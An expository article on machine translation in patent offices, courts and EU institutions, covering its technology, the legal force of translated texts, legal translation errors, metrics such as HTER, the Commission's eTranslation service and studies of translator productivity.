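# Machine translation in patent offices, courts and the European Commission

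## How machine translation works and what legal force a translation can have

Machine translation is translation that software produces with no human involvement in the output. Patent offices use it to read descriptions of inventions in languages their examiners do not know, some courts use it to draft translations of their judgments, and the institutions of the European Union use it in producing documents in 24 languages. The technology is much the same as that used to translate web pages, but the legal force of the resulting text can be very different. A translated regulation may bind a company, while an engineer may use a translated patent only to decide whether to examine the original more closely. The harm a mistake can do therefore depends on both how the software produces the text and what legal force the text has.

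### Four kinds of machine translation

Institutions have adopted four main kinds of machine translation: rule-based, statistical, neural and, most recently, large language models. The European Commission had a rule-based system as early as 1975, replaced it with a statistical one in June 2013 and moved to a neural one in 2017. *Translation in the European Union* (Clément-Wilz, de Laforcade and Cennamo, 2025) describes these changes and the later arrival of large language models.

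A rule-based system works from dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. The software parses the source sentence, replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent, and applies further rules to produce the target language's word order and endings. Its main weakness is ambiguity. Killman, in *Machine translation and legal terminology*, gives the example of the English word "complaint", which can mean an everyday expression of dissatisfaction, the document with which a plaintiff opens a lawsuit, or a document in which an investigator sets out probable cause for a federal charge. A dictionary that offers one default equivalent will often be wrong, and linguists can never write rules for all the exceptions.

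Statistical machine translation replaces most of those rules with counts from a large collection of texts and their human translations, aligned sentence by sentence. The software uses this collection to estimate how often a phrase in one language corresponds to a given phrase in the other. It also estimates, from texts in the target language alone, which sequences of words are usual there. In the classic version, it translates a source sentence f by searching for the target sentence e with the highest value of P(f | e) × P(e). The first factor measures how well e matches f, and the second measures how natural e is. Neighbouring words now help the software choose a meaning for "complaint". But because it assembles sentences from short phrases, it loses the connection between related words that are far apart in a long clause, and the output is often clumsy enough to make a reader wary.

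Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations. The network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. It then generates the translation one word or word fragment at a time, computing the probability of every possible continuation from the source and the words already generated. The result is more fluent than the output of statistical systems. However, this procedure doesn't guarantee that every source phrase is translated, so the system can drop a phrase and still produce a smooth sentence. Many systems also translate each sentence separately, so the term chosen in paragraph 3 has no influence on paragraph 40. Killman leaves open whether neural systems translate legal terminology more accurately than statistical ones when people, rather than automatic scores, judge the accuracy.

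A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and translation is one of the tasks it can perform. The user gives it an instruction and the source text. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), for instance, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues told their models to translate the following sentence into a named language and to output only the translation. A user can also add a glossary or the preceding pages. The model again computes one word fragment after another, but it draws on far more text than exists in aligned translations. Its mistakes tend to be well written. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), an expert assessment of three commercial models on the ancient medical Greek of Galen, found that fluent output could hide serious errors from anyone who did not know the source language. The worst errors clustered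 around rare technical terms, and all three models failed catastrophically on passages where the ratio of rare terms exceeded 0.30. That figure does not carry over to law, because modern statutes are much better represented in training texts than Galen is, at least in the larger languages. However, terms peculiar to a small legal system probably lead to similar errors.

### Translation memory and post-editing

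A translation memory is a different tool, although translators often see its suggestions on the same screen. It is a database of text segments, usually sentences, that people have already translated. When the same or a similar segment recurs, the software offers the earlier human translation. Translators at the European Commission have used such memories since 1997. Commission documents often build on previous texts or existing legislation, so much of the wording recurs, and reusing earlier translations helps to keep terminology consistent. The EU institutions' shared memory, Euramis, also supplies training data for the Commission's machine translation.

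Translation memories and machine translation fail in different ways. A translation memory reuses sentences written by human translators, so it returns nothing if nobody has translated a similar sentence before. Near matches are dangerous because an amended article may differ from its predecessor only by an added "not", which the stored translation will lack. Machine translation produces a sentence for any input, but no person has approved it.

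Raw output is machine translation that nobody has checked or corrected. Post-editing means correcting raw output until it meets a set standard, which can range from "a reader can follow the argument" to "fit for publication as law". For the higher standards, the post-editor has to compare each sentence with the source, because a translated sentence can read well even when something is missing. Clément-Wilz and colleagues argue that legal expertise is essential for post-editing, especially because many of the texts that EU institutions draft will be binding.

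### Four legal roles of a translated text

An authentic text is a language version that is itself the law or the judgment. The International Law Commission (1966), in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, proposed that a treaty authenticated in several languages should be equally authoritative in each, unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one text prevails if the texts diverge. A treaty can also have an "official" text, which the states have signed without accepting it as authoritative. The peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War gave the Italian text this status and made the French, English and Russian texts authentic.

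An official translation is prepared and issued by a public authority as its own, but it does not replace the authentic text. If the two differ, a court follows the authentic text, though it may consult the translation for guidance. The term is used loosely, and according to the reference entry *Official translation*, translation scholars who use it at all mostly mean certified or notarised copies of documents such as birth certificates and driving licences.

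An information-only translation has no legal effect, and the original prevails if the two differ. A typical example is a raw machine translation of a foreign patent, offered to anyone who wants to know roughly what the patent contains. Public bodies also disclaim the legal effect of some texts that are not translations. The consolidated version of the European Union's *Regulation No 1* (1958), which merges the original with its later amendments, opens with a notice that it is "purely a documentation tool" and has no legal effect. The notice refers readers to the Official Journal for the authentic versions.

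Finally, a translation can serve as evidence when someone files it to show a court, tribunal or office what a foreign-language document contains. Aceris Law, a law firm writing about international arbitration, mentions letters, emails, WhatsApp messages, licences and court decisions among the documents parties may submit in translation. The decision-maker decides how much weight to give the translation, and the other side can dispute it or file a better one. A translation's role can also change. For example, a machine translation that a patent office offers for information becomes evidence once an examiner relies on it to refuse an application.

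EU legislation belongs to the first group, in an unusually demanding form. *Regulation No 1* lists 24 official languages and requires the institutions to draft regulations and other documents of general application in all of them. Van der Jeught, in *Comparative Law and Language* (2026), describes how drafters mostly write in English and translators produce the other versions under considerable time pressure. All 24 versions are nevertheless equally valid and have the same legal effect, so the English draft has no priority, even where everyone knows that the others are translations of it. *Multilingualism and multijuralism assets of EU legislation and adjudication* calls this strong multilingualism, as opposed to weak multilingualism, in which only one language version is authentic and the others are official translations.

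Although all language versions of an EU law are equally valid, a reader who relies on only one can misjudge the law. Van der Jeught recounts the 2008 case of Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch cattle farmer prosecuted for tethering calves. The Dutch version of the directive referred to chains (*kettingen*), but Endendijk had used rope. The Court of Justice of the European Union compared the German, English, French and Italian versions, which all used a more general word, and held that the rules covered tying a calf by any means.

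### The errors that matter most in law

Translation researchers usually grade errors by their effect on meaning. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a paper on texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, defines a minor error as one that is worth correcting but does not materially mislead the reader about the main meaning. A major error changes the meaning, omits essential content, reverses a negation, assigns an action to the wrong party, adds unsupported content or mishandles an important term. This scale suits legal texts fairly well, except on consistency.

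A lost or reversed negation can turn a prohibition into a duty. A translation can also reverse a rule without adding or dropping the word "not". An EU regulation of 2014 bars companies in difficulty from certain state aid, and one test in its definition of "difficulty" exempts small and medium-sized firms that have existed for less than three years. The Romanian version exempted those that had existed for "at least three years", so the test applied to the younger firms instead. Van der Jeught reports that the Commission corrected the error only after more than six years. The Court of Justice later described the faulty wording as clear and unambiguous, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the mistake. The regulation predates the Commission's neural system by three years, so such errors are not peculiar to neural translation.

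Language models now preserve simple negations well. Nguyen and colleagues had six open models translate 216 sentences, each in an affirmative and a negated form, between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models preserved whether the main clause was affirmative or negative in at least 97% of cases from English and at least 93% into English. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the test used ordinary verbal negation, such as "did not testify", while statutes also negate through "unless", "except" and "not less than". Even a 3% failure rate would be intolerable in a code with several hundred prohibitions.

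An omitted phrase is harder to detect. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) has annotators mark omissions only in the source text, because the translation contains nothing to mark. The missing text may be a condition, an exception or one item in a list. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of Pali-to-English translations by recent language models, found that omission or truncation was the most common major error, well ahead of errors of negation. Grok 4.3's surplus of major errors included 48 such omissions, whereas GPT-5.5 had nine major errors of all kinds. The counts come from translations that the auditors had singled out as outliers, so they indicate which errors are most common but not how often they occur on a typical page.

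Machine translation can also choose a term from the wrong legal system, or one that isn't a legal term at all. Larceny in United States law is often *hurto* in Spanish, but Killman notes that where it involves forced entry into a building or vehicle the equivalent is *robo*, because Spanish law separates the two offences by the use of force. The translator has to know the facts of the case to choose between them, and a dictionary is not enough. Everyday meanings cause a similar problem. For example, *acción ejecutiva* means enforcement proceedings, but a literal translation gives "executive action". *Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026) studied translation into Mizo, a language of north-east India, and found that a neural model matched the human translator's choice between borrowing an English legal term and using a Mizo one in 150 of 230 segments. Most of the model's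 errors left the English word in place, which any reader can see. In five segments it chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as one meaning "troublemaker" for "accused".

The last of these errors is to translate one term in two ways. Lawyers tend to assume that a drafter who changes the word means something different. If "worker" in article 2 of a translated statute becomes "employee" in article 7, someone will eventually argue that the two articles cover different people. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* classifies inconsistent terminology as an error of fluency and style, separate from errors of accuracy, which is reasonable for a news story but too lenient for a statute. Inconsistent terminology is also a known weakness of machine translation. Clément-Wilz and colleagues cite a survey of almost 500 translators at international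 institutions, who complained that the software takes no account of consistent terminology or of each institution's house language.

### What BLEU and HTER measure

Developers have long judged translation software by numerical scores. One of these, BLEU, measures how many of the output's word sequences, of various lengths, also occur in one or more human reference translations. BLEU is easy to compute, but a correct translation that is worded differently from the references scores badly. The Mizo study found that copying text from the source also raises scores based on surface matches, even when the result is not a translation.

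HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate, comes closer to the work of a post-editor. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, asked people to edit machine output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, with as few changes as possible. Software then counted the edits. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a sequence of words, however long it is and however far it moves. For post-edited texts the formula is:

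HTER = number of edits needed to turn the raw output into the final text ÷ number of words in the final text

(The original study divided by the average length of separate reference translations. A translation office usually has only its own final text.)

Targeting matters because comparing output with an independent translation penalises harmless differences. In one example from Snover and colleagues, a fluent output had "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" in a different place and omitted "American" before "New York Times". It needed four edits to match a 13-word reference, an error rate of 31%, although only the missing word affected the content. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average error rate was 49.6% against independent references and 33.5% against targeted ones, and HTER agreed with human judgments of quality better than BLEU did.

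Every edit still counts the same, whatever it does to the meaning. Suppose the correct final text is this 20-word sentence: "The applicant shall not disclose the contents of the file to any third party before the date of the hearing." Two systems might produce the following.

| Raw output | Edits | HTER | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant shall not reveal the content of the file to any third party before the day of the hearing. | 3 | 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 | Unchanged |
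| The applicant shall disclose the contents of the file to any third party before the date of the hearing. | 1 | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 | A duty of secrecy becomes a duty to disclose |

The dangerous sentence scores better by a factor of three. More elaborate automatic metrics do not solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues used several to measure general quality but used a separate language model to judge negation, because researchers have widely reported that automatic metrics misjudge it.

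Averaging over a document makes the error even harder to see. If 99 out of 100 such sentences are perfect and one lacks its "not", the document has an HTER of 1 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0005. A document with three stylistic edits in every sentence scores 0.15, which is 300 times worse, even though a lawyer could rely on it without those edits. An average score estimates how much editing a text needs, but not its legal risk, which depends on which words are wrong and what rights or duties they affect.

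## eTranslation: how the Commission's system is built and who uses it

eTranslation is the European Commission's own machine translation service. It is free, works between 32 languages and produces raw output for EU staff, national administrations and nearly 125,000 registered users outside the EU institutions. DG Translation, the Commission's translation department, trains it on translations that people in those institutions have made since the 1990s. This training suits the service to EU legal language, but it also means that an old mistake can reappear in a new text.

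### From Systran to eTranslation

The Commission's first system was Systran, a rule-based program from a company of the same name. *Systran Machine Translation at the EC Commission* (Pigott, 1983) dates the start of development to February 1976, with English into French. French into English followed, and in 1979 the developers added English into Italian, reusing the existing analysis of English. Translators in Luxembourg could try all three language pairs from March 1981. Each new language still needed its own rules and dictionaries, so coverage grew slowly. EUROTRA, a more ambitious research project, ran from 1982 to 1994 and never delivered a working system, although *Handling multilingualism by the EU institutions* (Skorupa-Wulczynska and Zannina, 2025) credits it with a lasting influence on the language industry.

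Accounts differ on when the rule-based system went out of use. The European Commission's timeline gives 1998, while *Tehisaru toel mitmekeelselt* (Suviste, 2025), an Estonian article by a member of DG Translation's technology department, gives 2010. The later date fits better with a lawsuit over a version of the software that Systran worked on between December 1997 and March 2002. The General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had infringed Systran's copyright and know-how and ordered it to pay €12,001,000 (*The General Court orders the Commission to pay Systran liquidated damages*, 2010). In April 2013, Europolitics reported, the Court of Justice set aside the award, holding that the dispute was mainly contractual, that the General Court had no jurisdiction and that the case belonged before national courts.

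In the same year the Commission launched MT@EC, a statistical system it had built itself. It covered all 24 official languages from the start, in 552 combinations (24 × 23, counting each direction separately). This was possible because statistical systems learn from aligned translations, and the EU institutions already had a very large stock of them. The neural eTranslation replaced MT@EC on 15 November 2017. eTranslation has since added Arabic, Chinese, Icelandic, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian, which brings the total to 992 combinations.

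### How a document passes through the service

A user logs in and uploads one or more files, or pastes in up to 2,500 characters of text. The user then chooses the languages and a "style", which determines the translation engine. The European Commission's *Resources for language professionals* lists EU Formal Language for legal and institutional texts, General Text for letters and news articles, Finance, and two styles for case law, one built on the judgments of the Court of Justice.

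The styles differ in their training data. According to *eTranslation*, a project description from LuxProvide, the operator of Luxembourg's national supercomputer, the engines for formal language are trained on Euramis, the institutions' shared translation memory. The general engines also use large outside collections, some from the web. A lawyer who leaves a contract on General Text therefore gets an engine trained on many kinds of writing besides legal drafting. Conversely, an engine trained on EU legislation may make a witness's email sound like a regulation.

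Since 2024 users have also been able to upload a glossary of up to 250 terms for each language pair. A ministry can set its own term for an offence or a type of company and have it used throughout a translation. The limit is too low to cover a whole legal system but may well be enough for one statute.

The service returns a translated file with the original formatting, except that PDFs come back as Word documents. Professional translators can ask for TMX or XLIFF files, which translation software can open with each source sentence beside its raw translation, ready for post-editing. Other systems can connect to eTranslation directly, so a website can send text and publish the translation without anyone reading it first.

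The best neural engines are large and slow, and running them for every request would cost more than most providers can afford. According to LuxProvide, DG Translation has experimented with knowledge distillation, in which developers train a very large "teacher" model, or several, and then train a smaller "student" model on the teacher's translations. The student is faster and cheaper to run and should lose little quality, though it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. The project covered six language pairs and used tens of millions of segments from Euramis as material for the teachers.

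### What the 2025 upgrade changed

The 2025 upgrade added an optional large language model to the neural engines. When a user switches it on, Suviste explains, eTranslation searches earlier translations from the EU institutions for sentences identical or similar to each segment of the document. If it finds one, the language model uses it to improve the translation. Otherwise, the neural engine translates the segment as before.

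Suppose a new sentence reads "Member States shall submit the report by 30 June 2027", and an earlier regulation contained the same sentence with another date. The stored translation supplies the usual verb, word for "report" and word order, so the model only has to change the date. With a translation memory, the translator would have to change it. But if the new sentence contains an exception that the old one lacked, a model that follows the old translation too closely may leave it out and still produce a sentence that sounds like EU law.

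The method helps most with texts that resemble what the institutions have already translated. A draft regulation contains many sentences similar to earlier ones, but a national judgment about a lease contains few, so its translation will mostly be what the ordinary engine would have produced. Neighbouring sentences can also come from different processes, which may make it harder to keep terms consistent.

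The European Commission credits the upgrade with "dramatic improvements in translation quality" but publishes no scores alongside the claim. DG Translation does measure its engines, using BLEU, the translation edit rate, comparisons by its own linguists and feedback from users. It tests the larger engines before and after each retraining, at least twice a year. An engine with a good average score can still produce a translation that omits an exception.

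### How an error in Euramis can return

Euramis began in 1995 as a reference database for the Commission's translators and now holds documents and translations from all the EU institutions. *Using CEF Digital Service Infrastructures in the Smart4Health Project* (2020) put its size at over 1 billion sentences, most of them from legislative documents. In the presentation *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI*, Ellinides (2026), the head of DG Translation, put it at 2 billion, with another 400,000 added every day.

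When DG Translation accepts a request, its software sends the original to the Euramis database and retrieves any earlier translations of the same or similar passages. The translator works from these and may also consult eTranslation, which the European Commission describes as optional for its translators. The software then uploads the finished translation to Euramis, where later translators can find it and DG Translation collects training data for the engines.

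A mistake that nobody notices enters the same loop. For example, if a later text repeated the definition with the reversed three-year test from the Romanian state aid regulation, its translator would see the faulty sentence as an exact match with the authority of published law. Since 2025, the language model in eTranslation could also use the sentence as a match and pass the mistake on to an official in Bucharest who has no access to Euramis. The engines could also learn from it when they are next retrained.

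A single error is more dangerous in the first two routes, because they reuse the particular sentence that contains it. An engine learns from millions of sentences, so one reversed comparison will hardly affect it. But if translators have used the wrong term for years, the engine will learn it as the normal term. These risks follow from the way the system is built, and how often they occur is unknown.

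Post-editing adds another source of errors. If a translator accepts a wrong sentence from eTranslation, the software stores it as part of a finished translation, and the engine can later be trained on its own mistake. To guard against this, DG Translation has professional linguists filter and curate the data, and in-house staff evaluate the work of contractors, who produced 36% of the department's output in 2025. Still, a correction published in the Official Journal does not necessarily reach the database, where someone has to find and change the old segment as well. Since 2007, DG Translation has also released a public translation memory drawn from EU legislation, and it cannot remove errors from copies that other people have already downloaded and used to train their own systems.

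Suviste reports that eTranslation deletes uploaded texts within 24 hours and that DG Translation does not train its engines on them. If eTranslation drops a "not" from a ministry's document, the mistake can do harm wherever the ministry sends the translation, but DG Translation will not train the engine on either the mistake or the ministry's correction.

### 890 million pages

The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) gives eTranslation's volume for every year since its launch.

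| Year | Pages (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 |
| 2018 | 41 |
| 2019 | 95 |
| 2020 | 70 |
| 2021 | 205 |
| 2022 | 176 |
| 2023 | 197 |
| 2024 | 764 |
| 2025 | 890 |

The service opened in mid-November 2017, so the first figure either covers about six weeks or includes some of MT@EC's traffic. The number of pages translated has grown unevenly since then, falling in 2020 and 2022 and almost quadrupling in 2024. The Commission gives no reason for the 2024 increase. One busy website or database connected to the service can generate many pages, so the number of users may not have risen as sharply. According to the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), the service averaged over 2 million pages a day in 2024, with peaks of up to 7 million.

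DG Translation itself produced 2,499,000 pages in 2025. Dividing one number by the other gives a ratio of about 356 to 1:

890,000,000 ÷ 2,499,000 ≈ 356

The first number counts pages of raw output, including pages someone glanced at once and pages a website requested automatically. The second counts finished translations that the department delivered, 57% of them for law-making. Some pages probably appear in both counts, because a translator may have used eTranslation for a first draft.

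The ratio nevertheless means that DG Translation can have revised at most 0.28% of eTranslation's output, even if every page the department delivered had started as raw output from the system. The department had 1,895 staff in 2025, 68% of them language experts. To revise everything, each expert would have had to revise nearly 700,000 pages that year, or about 3,000 every working day.

DG Translation did not check the other 99.7%, but others may have checked some of it. The Parliament, the Council and the Court of Justice employ their own translators, and officials and freelancers can correct what they receive. No published figure shows how much of this work anyone did. In 2025, eTranslation produced more than three times as many pages as Euramis holds after three decades (roughly 270 million).

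### Who may use it and on what terms

Besides the EU institutions, the service is open to public administrations, universities, non-governmental organisations, small businesses (including self-employed people), projects under the EU's Digital Europe programme and candidates for EU posts. Users must be based in an EU country or a country affiliated with the programme, and those outside the EU institutions have to register. A self-employed lawyer can therefore use eTranslation for a client's documents, but large law firms and private individuals are not on the European Commission's list of eligible users. Members of the public mostly see its translations on websites that use the service.

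The confidentiality terms are stricter than those of many free translation websites. Users keep ownership of their texts, the Commission does not share them with third parties, and users can have a translation deleted immediately instead of waiting up to 24 hours. Interoperable Europe's *Multilingual Services@EC* adds that the Commission keeps records about users, though not their documents, for 18 months. According to the same paper, the access point is in the Commission's own data centre, but the engines run on cloud servers in Amsterdam. The European Commission's service page says all data stay "within the Commission's firewalls", so the firewalls must also cover these rented servers.

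The guidance is less clear on how sensitive a document may be. A European Commission leaflet tells users not to upload anything classified RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED or higher. The Slovenian version of a January 2026 Commission brochure, *Večjezične storitve na podlagi umetne inteligence*, tells them not to upload confidential documents (*zaupni dokumenti*), a phrase that can be read more broadly. Suviste, however, recommends the service for texts that contain sensitive data. A prosecutor's file is usually confidential but has no EU classification, so a justice ministry would want to settle the point before its staff upload one.

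The Commission is much clearer about quality, describing the output as raw and suitable for getting the gist of a text or as a starting point for a professional translator. Its notice on machine-translated Commission web pages, *Use of machine translation on Europa*, says that quality varies between texts and language pairs, and that the Commission does not guarantee accuracy and "accepts no liability for possible errors". In terms of legal force, such a page is an information-only translation.

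According to the same notice, readers should not use eTranslation for EU legislation at all. Authentic versions of EU legislation already exist in all 24 official languages, and a machine translation of the English version would give a Dutch reader a second Dutch text with no legal force. The service's style for EU formal language is useful for documents that resemble legislation but have no official translation, such as a draft, an opinion or a national decree.

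### National administrations and justice bodies

EU institutions and national administrations use eTranslation most. In 2024 Germany, Spain and Poland had the most pages translated. Lithuania came sixth and Estonia twelfth, which is high for countries of their size, while Latvia used the service much less. Suviste reads this as a sign that the Baltic states are making machine translation part of their administrative work. That is plausible, but the national totals also include businesses and universities, and one heavily used website could move a small country several places up the table.

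The Commission's totals do not separate courts, prosecutors and justice ministries from other public bodies. Suviste illustrates legal use with a civil servant in a ministry's legal department who uses eTranslation to produce first versions of draft laws and regulations in English and French. The legal style and the ministry's own glossary make the terms more consistent, and the department can quickly send the drafts to experts in other member states. She names no ministry and gives no measure of the time saved or the errors found.

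The example is realistic, because governments often need foreign comments on a draft while its wording is still changing, and a full human translation of each version would arrive too late. The foreign expert probably doesn't read Estonian, so they can't check the translation against the draft. If the translation omits an exception, the expert may object to a rule that nobody proposed. That does little damage if the civil servant in Tallinn notices the misunderstanding. A translation error does more damage if it hides a real problem in the draft from the expert.

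In another of Suviste's examples, the person using eTranslation is better placed to check its output. A finance ministry official receives documents in English, French and German every week, uses eTranslation to translate them into Estonian, and edits the result before sending it to colleagues. The official is editing in the target language and can consult the original. Suviste insists that a person must always review the output before final use and remains responsible for it. She considers a professional translator or lawyer-linguist indispensable in some situations because of terms such as "discovery", which in litigation means the sharing of evidence before trial.

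The documented public uses of eTranslation are mainly informational. It supplies translations for the Commission's websites on migration policy and on customs and taxation, and for the presidency of the Council of the EU. Skorupa-Wulczynska and Zannina recount that the institutions used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to publish health information in all the official languages. Some of these pages explain rules that readers may act on, for instance when they apply for a residence permit or import goods. The disclaimer protects the Commission, but readers still have to check the translation against the original.

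### Smaller languages

Machine translation improves with more training text, and some languages have far more text on the web than others. Common Crawl is a huge archive of web pages that developers widely use to train large language models. According to the European Commission, Latvian makes up 0.09% of it, Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%. The less represented half of the EU's official languages together make up only 2.4%.

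Euramis covers the official languages far more evenly, because EU law has to exist in all of them, however few people speak them. In 2024 DG Translation delivered between about 89,000 and 140,000 pages in each of the 24 languages. An engine for formal EU language can therefore learn from plenty of Maltese or Estonian legislation. But English was the source of 2.17 million of the department's 2.34 million pages that year, so the smaller languages appear mostly as translations from English. The institutions' files contain much less ordinary Maltese, such as the language of a police statement or a tenancy agreement.

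The Commission tried to fill that gap with the European Language Resource Coordination, which began in 2015 to collect texts and translations in all the official languages, with special support for those with little data. This material was used to train the neural engines. Interoperable Europe still lists the scarcity of data for less common languages among the service's main difficulties. It also says the Commission took on the task itself because commercial providers tend to overlook languages with few speakers.

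An outside comparison suggests that the effort had some success. *From Zero to Production* (2022) tested its new systems for translating between Ukrainian and the Baltic languages against eTranslation in May 2022, soon after refugees from Ukraine began to arrive. The new systems were marginally better for Ukrainian and Lithuanian in both directions but substantially worse from Ukrainian into Latvian. Although the scores were automatic and DG Translation has since retrained its engines several times, the results show that a purpose-built rival could not easily beat the Commission's service in languages that the market neglects.

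How well eTranslation serves a language still depends largely on whether it is an official EU language. Skorupa-Wulczynska and Zannina count some 60 regional and minority languages in the EU, with 40 to 50 million speakers, and argue that the institutions' language technology puts them at a systematic disadvantage. Catalan and Basque, for example, are not among eTranslation's 32 languages and lack the steady supply of translated legislation that provides training data for Maltese.

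### The EU Institutional LLM

The Commission's newest remedy is its own large language model, the EU Institutional LLM. Slator (2026) reports that DG Translation released it on 16 July 2026 in a base version and a version that follows instructions. Both versions build on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. Only legal entities based in the EU can obtain the files, but anyone who has them may modify and reuse them under the Apache 2.0 licence.

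EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* sets out DG Translation's plan to continue training Mixtral on more than 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from Euramis. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Continued training changes the whole model, whereas fine-tuning would adapt it to a narrower task. Each of the smaller official languages contributes at least 1 billion tokens. If the total is about 100 billion, even Maltese makes up around 1% of the material, about thirty times its share of Common Crawl.

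The main technical obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new languages tends to lose some of its ability in those it already knew. The team planned to counter this with replay, which mixes older kinds of training material with the new. The team had first tried continued training on a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, with only Slovenian and Croatian.

According to DG Translation, the new model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, on a benchmark drawn from EU institutional texts. This was to be expected after training on 100 billion tokens of such texts. The result shows that the extra training worked, but Mixtral is old by 2026 standards, and the result leaves open how the new model compares with current commercial ones and how well it translates a national statute.

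The model currently powers eSummary, the Commission's service for summarising documents, and DG Translation intends to use later versions in more of its tools. Because the model was trained on Euramis, any terms that translators have rendered wrongly for years will be in its training data. DG Translation has also published a test, EU MMLU, for which professional translators and students translated over 1,000 multiple-choice questions without starting from machine output. The first release covers 16 official languages. The test measures whether a model can answer questions in languages such as Latvian or Maltese, so a good score wouldn't show that the model can translate a prohibition into them without dropping the "not".

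## What Commission translators found when they used machine translation

Published figures from 2018 show that Commission translators worked somewhat faster with machine translation. One study measured a time saving of 12 to 14% on newly translated sentences, and another estimated 17% on a whole page. Neither measured how long a colleague then took to revise the text, or how many errors remained. Translators complained that one sentence of the output could be excellent and the next one wrong, so they had to check everything.

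Translators at DG Translation normally work with software that first offers matches from Euramis and brings in machine output only where it finds no sufficiently similar match. The translator can insert the whole machine-translated sentence and correct it, or type into an empty segment while the software suggests words from the machine version. Arnejšek and Unk (2020) point out in *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene* that the second method leaves no trace in the file. Nobody can therefore tell afterwards how much of a finished translation came from eTranslation.

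### A month of real assignments

The most careful measurement is a 2020 study by Lieve Macken and Arda Tezcan of Ghent University and Daniel Prou of the Commission. Twelve French and eight Finnish translators, all with at least ten years' experience, volunteered. For a month at the end of 2018, they worked on their usual assignments to the usual deadlines, with machine translation switched on for only one half of each document. They alternated which half from one document to the next, because a translator knows the subject better by the second half.

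The researchers timed each segment from when the translator finished the previous one, because the software recorded when a translator last changed a segment but not when they opened it. This works only if the translator goes straight through the text. Often they didn't, and the researchers discarded 1,400 of 2,549 French segments and 1,202 of 2,511 Finnish ones for this reason. They also dropped segments that took less than half a second per word, which a translator had probably saved by accident, and those that took more than 30 seconds per word, which probably included a break or a phone call. About a third of the segments remained, 869 in French and 897 in Finnish.

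This filter may exclude some of the time the study set out to measure. If a translator accepts a wrong term and comes back three pages later to correct it, the filter drops the correction time because the segment is out of sequence. Translators also go back to sentences they wrote without help, so the filter does not necessarily favour machine translation. But errors that surface late are one of the main complaints about machine translation.

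| | French | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Statistical | Neural |
| Average time saved on new segments | 12% | 14% |
| Individual results (five translators each) | 36% slower to 21% faster | 11% to 21% faster |
| Average HTER | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Machine-translated segments left unchanged | 8% | 6% |

The individual results cover only translators with at least 25 usable segments both with and without machine translation. Three of the five French translators were faster with it and two were slower, one by 2% and the other by 36%. All five Finnish translators were faster with machine translation.

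The Finnish translators made about four edits for every ten words and the French translators about three, yet the Finnish translators saved slightly more time. Some of the difference in edits is due to Finnish grammar, which packs more into each word, but a count of edited characters was also higher for Finnish. Within each language, HTER (the number of edits per word) predicted the time a segment took only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.33 for French and 0.40 for Finnish.

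The time translators spent reading explains much of this. Even when a translator left a machine-translated segment unchanged, it took about a third as long as a translation from scratch in Finnish and about half as long in French. These segments were short, around ten words on average, but the translator still had to compare them with the original. Perfect output would therefore have saved the Finnish translators at most about two thirds of their time on new segments, unless they stopped checking.

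Of the 20 participants, 17 believed that machine translation made them faster. The other three thought it made no difference, but the researchers measured one as 21% faster, one as 12% faster and one as 36% slower. The average impression happened to be right, but translators' estimates of their own speed are evidence of how the work feels and can't replace a measurement.

The percentage of time saved is smaller for a whole document than for its new segments. New segments contained 42% of the translated words in French and 47% in Finnish, and the rest came from the translation memory. If every word took the same time, a 14% saving on 47% of the words would shorten the work on a Finnish text by 6.6% (0.14 × 0.47). New sentences take longer than stored ones, so the true figure is probably higher, but translators also revise colleagues' work, and machine translation saves no time on that. One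 participant wrote that typing was "a very small fraction of the work" and that research and the clarity of the original mattered far more.

The study cannot show that the neural engine was better than the statistical one, because the two groups differed in language as well as in engine. It also assumed that the finished translations were good enough, since the usual standards applied to both halves. The study is now out of date, because the Commission has replaced the French engine, retrained the Finnish one many times and added a large language model to eTranslation. There appears to be no published timing of Commission translators using the current system.

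### Twelve Polish sentences and a stopwatch

The Polish department ran its own test in the summer of 2018. For three months, nine translators used machine translation for every segment that had no match of at least 75% in the translation memory. Stefaniak (2020), in *Evaluating the usefulness of neural machine translation for the Polish translators*, analysed 48 of their texts, which contained 3,178 machine-translated segments, and compared the raw output with the final version. The average edit rate was 0.42, close to the Finnish figure. It was lower for legislative texts (0.34) than for others such as press releases and letters (0.49), probably because legislation repeats standard phrases that the engine had been trained on. On average, 12.7% of the segments in a text needed no editing.

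The translators found the Polish fluent and the errors hard to see. In one source sentence, the ceilings on fishing capacity "must be respected" and aid for buying a new vessel must not lead to exceeding them. The machine version left out "must be respected" and joined the rest into a grammatical sentence in which the ceilings and the aid must not lead to exceeding the ceilings. In another, "stocks" appeared twice, and the engine translated it first as inventories and then as fish. It also retranslated the titles of legal acts, which translators must quote exactly as published in the Official Journal.

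Stefaniak gave six of the translators twelve sentences and timed them with a stopwatch as each translated six from scratch and post-edited the other six. All six were faster when post-editing, though one was only slightly faster (0.27 words per second against 0.26). On average, they post-edited 0.32 words per second and translated 0.22 from scratch.

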